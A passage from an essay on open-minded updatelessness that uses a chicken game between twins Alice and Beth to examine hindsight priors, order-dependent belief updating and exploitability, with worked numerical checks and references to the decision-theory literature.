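3. It learns to separate the fourth from the fifth, and rules out the fifth. It gives the third and fourth 1/2 each.

A single prior of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, conditioned on the evidence at each stage, produces all these numbers. Piermont shows that such a prior exists whenever each step follows extended Bayesianism and the agent never learns something it previously believed was impossible.

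The second requirement is necessary. If the agent starts with probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for three possibilities, it can become certain of the first and later move to 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The rule permits both steps because each follows evidence that had a probability of 0, but no single prior could make the second and third possibilities swap probabilities. Alice took a step of this kind when the predictor made a dare, which her old prior had given a probability of 0.

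Piermont's theorem covers one sequence of discoveries at a time, so it can't show that order is irrelevant. Alice's beliefs about Jan all come from the prior 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, and Beth's all come from 1/2, 1/4, 1/4. Each twin is consistent throughout, but they disagree with each other. They have to compare the two sequences to detect the effect of order.

### Whether order dependence is a fault

Philosophers have had a similar debate about Jeffrey conditionalisation, the rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Suppose Beth looks at a piece of cloth in dim light and initially gives "it is green" a probability of 0.5. If one look sets this at 0.8 and the next at 0.6, she ends at 0.6, but in the opposite order she ends at 0.8. Some philosophers concluded that the rule is defective because the order of the evidence shouldn't matter.

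Marc Lange defended the rule in 2000 by arguing that the two sequences don't contain the same experiences. Two looks can both leave Beth's probability at 0.6 and still provide very different evidence, since a look that lowers it from 0.8 counts against green and one that raises it from 0.5 counts in favour.

Hartry Field had already proposed in 1978 that an experience should determine how much the odds change rather than the final probability. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds on green by 4, and going from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the two experiences give odds of 6 to 1 in either order, a probability of about 0.86. Garber objected that ten identical looks, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would take Beth from 0.5 to about 0.98, even though she learned nothing new after the first.

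Field's factors are like fixed relative weights, and a resulting probability of 0.8 is like a fixed share. A version of Garber's objection applies here too. If Alice thinks of "a driver who always dares" and later of "a driver who never swerves", and doesn't notice that these are the same type, she will add its weight twice.

Lange's argument helps reverse Bayesianism, but not the twins' rule. A share of 1/3 for D means that D is half as likely as everything else on the list combined. This is a stronger claim about D when the list contains N and C than when it contains only N. Reverse Bayesianism allows an agent to choose a smaller share for D when the list contains both. The twins always use 1/3, so they change their opinion of D relative to N for no reason.

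Jonathan Weisberg raised a harder problem in 2009, arguing that neither ordinary conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy two widely accepted requirements together: that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter, and that the significance of an experience should always depend on background beliefs. For example, Beth should learn less from looking at the cloth if she suspects that the lamp is tinted.

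The weights of new hypotheses can depend on one another in a similar way. Suppose the twins had heard before time 0 about several crashes that witnesses blamed on faulty brakes. Beth thinks of the cheat first and gives D a weight of 0.2, because tampering explains the crashes. When she thinks of C, she realises that crazy drivers would explain some of them equally well, and that D's weight should be only 0.1. Alice thinks of C first, so she gives D a weight of 0.1 immediately. If Beth kept her old ratio of D to N, her weight for D would be twice Alice's.

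Beth can avoid this because she still has her time-0 evidence and is rebuilding her prior from that standpoint, so she can reconsider the weight of D as well as choose one for C. Jeffrey's rule uses only current probabilities and the latest experience, so it has no step for reconsidering what an earlier look showed. Open-minded agents therefore have less excuse than agents who use Jeffrey's rule for letting order affect their credences.

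The twins learn the order of their discoveries after time 0, so that order doesn't belong in their hindsight priors, even if it is informative because people tend to think of the most common types first. A permissivist might say that both priors are rational and that order merely picks one. Neither twin would then be irrational, but order would give them no better reason for their choices than a coin toss, and other players could still influence their priors by choosing what to mention first.

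The order of discovery can affect what the twins do even when their priors agree. If Alice spends the only free night fitting a bumper and then thinks of the cheat, she can no longer guard the car. Beth still can if she thinks of both types before the night begins. They act differently because Alice has fewer options left, not because either prior is wrong.

### When early discoveries change the principles

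An open-minded agent may also change its principles for setting priors. The order of discovery can then matter again, even if each principle gives the same prior for a complete list regardless of that order.

Suppose both twins start with equal division from scratch. Alice thinks of the crazy predictor and gives him probability 1/2. She then divides crazy predictors into those who enjoy crashing and those who have sworn never to swerve, which raises their total to 2/3. Later she decides that equal division is a bad principle and adopts the simplicity rule, which gives crazy predictors a total of 1/17.

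Beth thinks of drivers who enjoy crashing and gives them a probability of 1/2. Later she thinks of drivers who have sworn never to swerve, and gives each of the three types 1/3. This raises the total for drivers who always dare to 2/3, but she sees no reason to give up equal division, because she has added a type she hadn't considered.

The twins now have the same list and the same time-0 evidence. Alice always dares and Beth swerves when dared. Either principle would have given them the same prior if they had both used it, but their early discoveries led them to different principles.

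They can look for this kind of effect by working through each other's discoveries. Schipper notes that someone who has drawn a red ball and then a blue one may be able to work out what she would have predicted after the first draw had that ball been blue. Similarly, Beth can imagine having thought of all crazy predictors as one type before dividing them. If she regards the jump from 1/2 to 2/3 as a flaw, she should give up equal division too.

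Ten discoveries have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the twins can't try them all. They will learn most from orders that group the hypotheses differently, since those exposed the problem for Alice. They should also compare their reasons for adopting each principle, because two orders may give the same number by chance.

This may not bring them to agreement. Suppose Alice's early discoveries taught her to value simplicity above everything, while Beth's taught her to value principles that would have predicted earlier drivers well. Each may then review the other's discoveries, judge them by her own standard and keep her own principle. There may be no better principle for them to find, so they can't assume that further reflection would lead them to agree.

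An agent that foresees this might want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent may have reason to become closed-minded if it believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse. But if Alice committed early for that reason, the order of discovery would matter more, because she would be stuck with whatever principles her first few discoveries had led her to.

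## A full reconstruction with numbers, and the checks on it

Suppose again that Alice starts out certain of N. The predictor dares, and C occurs to her. Before she has to move, she also thinks of F, a predictor who dares against anyone who always dares and swerves for everyone else. A driver could behave this way out of a sense of fairness. He would rather crash than give in to a bully, and he doesn't take advantage of anyone willing to give way. So F may not be too strange for Alice to consider, even though he acts against his own interest every time in the basic game.

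### From the log to the prior

Alice puts time 0 on the morning of the game. By then she had read a log of earlier games covering 445 drivers, each of whom had played both opponents who always dare and opponents who swerve when dared. Their entries follow three patterns:

- 400 drivers swerved for opponents who always dare and dared against opponents who swerve when dared.
- 25 drivers dared against everyone.
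- 20 drivers dared against opponents who always dare and swerved for opponents who swerve when dared.

When N was the only type she knew, she blamed faulty brakes for the 25 and assumed a clerk had muddled the entries for the 20. She now thinks C explains the 25 better and F explains the 20 better. She had all these entries at time 0, so her hindsight prior can use her new reading of them.

She gives N a relative weight of 1. C then has a weight of 25/400 = 0.0625, and F has 20/400 = 0.05. (Her simplicity rule also gave C 1/16 of N's weight, so the rule and the record agree here.) Her utility against each type is:

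| Type | Relative weight | Always dare (dd) | Swerve when dared (ds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 1 | 0 (he swerves) | −1 (he dares) |
| C | 0.0625 | −10 (he dares) | −1 (he dares) |
| F | 0.05 | −10 (he dares) | 0 (he swerves) |

The expected utilities are therefore

U(dd) = −10(p(C) + p(F))

U(ds) = −(1 − p(F))

Dividing each weight by the total gives:

| Types on the list | p(N) | p(C) | p(F) | U(dd) | U(ds) | Better policy |
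| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 1 | | | 0 | −1 | Always dare |
| N and C | 0.941 | 0.059 | | −0.588 | −1 | Always dare |
| N, C and F | 0.899 | 0.056 | 0.045 | −1.011 | −0.955 | Swerve when dared |

Thinking of C doesn't change her policy, but thinking of F as well does, even though F is rarer than C.

There is a quicker way to compare the policies. Against N, daring is better than swerving by 1. Against C it is worse by 9, and against F it is worse by 10. If n, c and f are the numbers of drivers of each type, Alice should always dare when

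n > 9c + 10f

Before she thinks of F, the comparison is between 400 and 225, so she dares. Afterwards it is between 400 and 425, so she swerves. The same formula works with relative weights, and it leaves out timid drivers because she loses nothing to them under either policy.

### Five checks

The two policies differ by only 0.056 after Alice thinks of F, so a small mistake at any step could have given her the wrong one. She can check the steps where mistakes are most likely:

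1. Sensitivity: how far can each input move before the policy changes?
2. Ratios: does the new type explain cases that she had already counted under an old one?
3. Evidence: has the predictor's dare raised the weight of C or F?
4. Order: would she get the same prior if she had thought of the types in a different order?
5. Motive: can she defend each weight without mentioning the payoffs?

For the sensitivity check, she puts C's weight of 0.0625 into the formula and finds that swerving is better only if F's weight is above 0.04375. That threshold corresponds to 17.5 drivers, and she has 20. If the clerk did muddle three of those entries, she should dare. Small changes to the other inputs would also reverse the result. With F at 0.05, she should dare if C's weight is below about 0.056, or if a crash is worth −9.4 instead of −10.

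A mistake near the threshold would make little difference. If F's true weight is 0.04 and she swerves, she does about 0.03 worse on average than if she had dared. If all 20 entries are the clerk's mistakes, she does about 0.41 worse by swerving.

She may be able to say only that between 10 and 20 of the entries are genuine. Her hindsight prior is then a set that doesn't rank the two policies, so if she has adopted the rule against switching in such cases, she keeps daring.

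Types she still hasn't thought of are less of a worry. Any that always dare would give her more reason to swerve, and any that always swerve would make no difference. She would go back to daring only if the new types behaved like N and had a total weight above 0.0625, which would make them more common than C.

### Drivers counted under the wrong type

The check on ratios matters most when the log is less complete. Suppose the clerk did muddle all 20 odd entries, so they give no support to F. But 12 of the 25 drivers Alice had counted as crazy had only ever played opponents who always dare, and witnesses noted that these 12 were angry about being bullied. F explains these 12 drivers better than C does, so C's weight falls to 13/400 = 0.0325 and F gets 12/400 = 0.03.

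The total weight of C and F is still 0.0625, so always daring is worth −0.588, the same as before she thought of F. Swerving when dared is worth −0.972, so she should dare.

If she had kept C at 0.0625 and added 0.03 for F, she would have counted the 12 drivers twice. With 12 drivers she would still have dared, but with 18 the double counting would have made her swerve. Moving a driver from C to F raises the right-hand side of her formula by only 1, whereas adding an F driver she hadn't counted before raises it by 10. So she needs to know whether F adds to the number of dangerous drivers or only describes some of them better.

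In this version, the ratio of C to N falls from 1:16 to 13:400. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 1:16, but that ratio was based partly on the 12 drivers, and they no longer support it.

### Keeping the dare out of the weights

Alice has to leave the predictor's dare out of both weights. If she used it while F was on the list, she would also have no stable plan.

Suppose she plans always to dare. N would then have swerved, so the dare rules out N and leaves C with a probability of 5/9 and F with 4/9. If she used these numbers as her prior, always daring would be worth −10 and swerving about −0.56, so she would switch to swerving. But if she plans to swerve, F would have swerved too, so the dare rules out F. That leaves N with 16/17 and C with 1/17, and by those numbers she should dare. Whichever policy she starts with, updating on the dare makes her switch to the other. She avoids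 this cycle by using weights that don't depend on the dare.

Under the correct weights, Alice should swerve. If her opponent dares, an Alice who swerves can infer that she isn't facing F. She therefore gives way to N or C because of how F would have treated her if she had planned to dare.

Her choice of policy may not reveal a mistake here. If she had planned to dare and let the dare inflate both weights, she would swerve, which happens to be right. So she has to check the weights themselves by tracing each one back to the log.

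### Thinking of F first

If Alice had thought of F before C, her list would have contained N with weight 1 and F with weight 0.05. Always daring would have been worth −0.476 and swerving −0.952, so she would have dared. Adding C with weight 0.0625 then gives the same three probabilities as before, because the relative weights are fixed whatever the order of discovery. She dares after discovering either C or F alone and swerves after discovering both.

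Alice needs to compare the priors as well as the policies, because an unsound method can give the same policy in both orders. Suppose there were 17 F drivers instead of 20. By the formula, she should dare, since 400 is greater than 225 + 170. But if she uses fixed shares, with C always entering at 25/425 and F at 17/417, always daring comes out at −0.972 in either order, while swerving comes out at −0.959 if she thinks of C first and −0.962 if she thinks of F first. She would therefore wrongly swerve in both orders.

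The order in which Alice thought of the types can also affect how she reads the log. If the witnesses had left no notes about the 12 drivers who had only played opponents who always dare, C and F would explain those entries equally well. Alice might then assign them to whichever type she had thought of first. To prevent this, she should reread the whole log with all three types on her list.

### Sorting the log without the payoffs

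After a dare, Alice would like a reason to swerve, and 18 genuine F entries would give her one. She could easily count the last few doubtful entries as F, so she has Bob sort the drivers, again without telling him the payoffs or what the predictor did. She should dare if he finds 17 F drivers and swerve if he finds 20.

She might instead want to keep her reputation for daring and be tempted to leave F out because he is inconvenient. The imaginary objector in Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that advising people to trim their priors like this without a reason is advising them "to be delusional".

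Alice may also stop looking for new types once her list supports the policy she wants, and Bob can't help with this bias. If she was hoping for a reason to swerve and thinking of F gave her one, she may not look for types that would favour daring. She should either fix the length of her search before working out which policy is better, or search for as long after an answer she likes as she would after one she dislikes.

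### Which policies are still open

With her prior settled, Alice has to choose the best of the available policies, meaning those that match what she has already done.

Suppose that before the game she could have given up 0.3 in payoff to play a different driver, whom she knew to be normal. She declined because, under her old prior, she was certain to face N anyway. Under her hindsight prior, switching drivers and always daring would have been worth −0.3, which is better than anything she can get now. Since that policy is no longer available, she chooses the best remaining one and swerves.

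Her awareness limits her options too, because Macé and colleagues count it as part of her history. With F added to their example, Alice has four possible histories:

| History | What she sees | Types she knows of | Her action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | A swerve | N | Dare |
| h2 | A dare | N | Dare |
| h3 | A dare | N and C | Dare |
| h4 | A dare | N, C and F | Dare or swerve |

Her policy now has four letters, and at h4 she compares dddd with ddds. The predictor knows that if he dares, she will think of C and F before she moves, so he responds to the last letter.

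Macé and colleagues borrow this way of describing games from a 2013 paper by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. Each game has several trees, some more detailed than others, and a player who is unaware of something sees the game as one of the less detailed trees. Foo and Schipper explain in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) that a player's information set therefore records both what she knows and what she can conceive of. A player also expects to keep her current view of the game, even if it is about to change, so at h3 Alice makes no plans for h4.

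So she never draws up the four-letter policy herself. Schipper (2023), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, says that a player doesn't necessarily "own" her full strategy at the start of such a game. He treats a strategy as the modeller's list of answers to questions about what she would do if she saw the game in one way or another.

In his example, Rowena decides whether to tell Colin about an action called M. If she tells him, he chooses M. If she doesn't, he sees a smaller game that contains neither M nor her decision to keep quiet about it, and he chooses B. His strategy is "M if told, B if not", but he can't plan the first half until he has heard of M. Rowena can predict both halves, so she keeps quiet. Macé and colleagues give the predictor the same advantage over Alice by assuming he is fully aware from the start.

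Foo and Schipper also point out that an unaware player who can't explain how she reached her present position may invent past events that would account for it, even if she remembers everything she did. Alice might make a similar mistake at h2. She knows only of N, and N would dare only if he expected her to swerve, so she might wrongly conclude that she had been planning to swerve all along. Foo and Schipper add a condition to their model that rules out false beliefs about past events.

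The four histories also explain why Alice can't use another policy that would get round F. In the game with only N and C, she never had a reason to swerve for a predictor who had already swerved. With F on the list, she does. Consider the policy sd, which is to swerve if he swerves and dare if he dares. This isn't always daring, so F swerves, and so does N, because he would crash if he dared. Suppose that both players swerving costs Alice 0.2. Then

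U(sd) = −0.2(1 − p(C)) − 10p(C) = −0.75

which is better than −0.955. It stays better as long as the cost of both swerving is below about 0.42.

But Alice thought of C and F only because the predictor dared. If he had swerved, she would have been at h1, where N is the only type she knows and daring is plainly best. Nothing she discovers at h4 can change what she would have done at h1. If she had thought of C and F before the predictor moved, she could have chosen sd. Her hindsight prior would be the same in both cases, but she would have a better policy open to her. (The policy works only because F punishes nobody except those who always dare. If he also dared against anyone who would meet a dare with a dare, it would end in a crash.)

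### Optimality and exploitation

If Alice's best policy is to swerve at h4, N can profit by daring, which brings her there. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some type of adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and the policies the agent then prefers do worse against that type than its earlier ones. Both judgements use the agent's new prior. Alice meets this definition, since against N she gets −1 by swerving and would have got 0 by daring. She could avoid exploitation by keeping her earlier policy whenever a change would make her exploitable, but here that means always daring, which is worth −1.011 by her hindsight prior, while swerving is worth −0.955. Macé and colleagues conclude that an open-minded agent can't always be both unexploitable and optimal in advance. They prefer optimality, because an agent that endorses its new prior and won't accept a policy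 that is worse by that prior has to accept that some adversaries will exploit it. Their preference seems right in this case, because if Alice had known of all three types from the start and had been choosing between the same two policies, she would also have swerved when dared, and N would have taken the same advantage of her.
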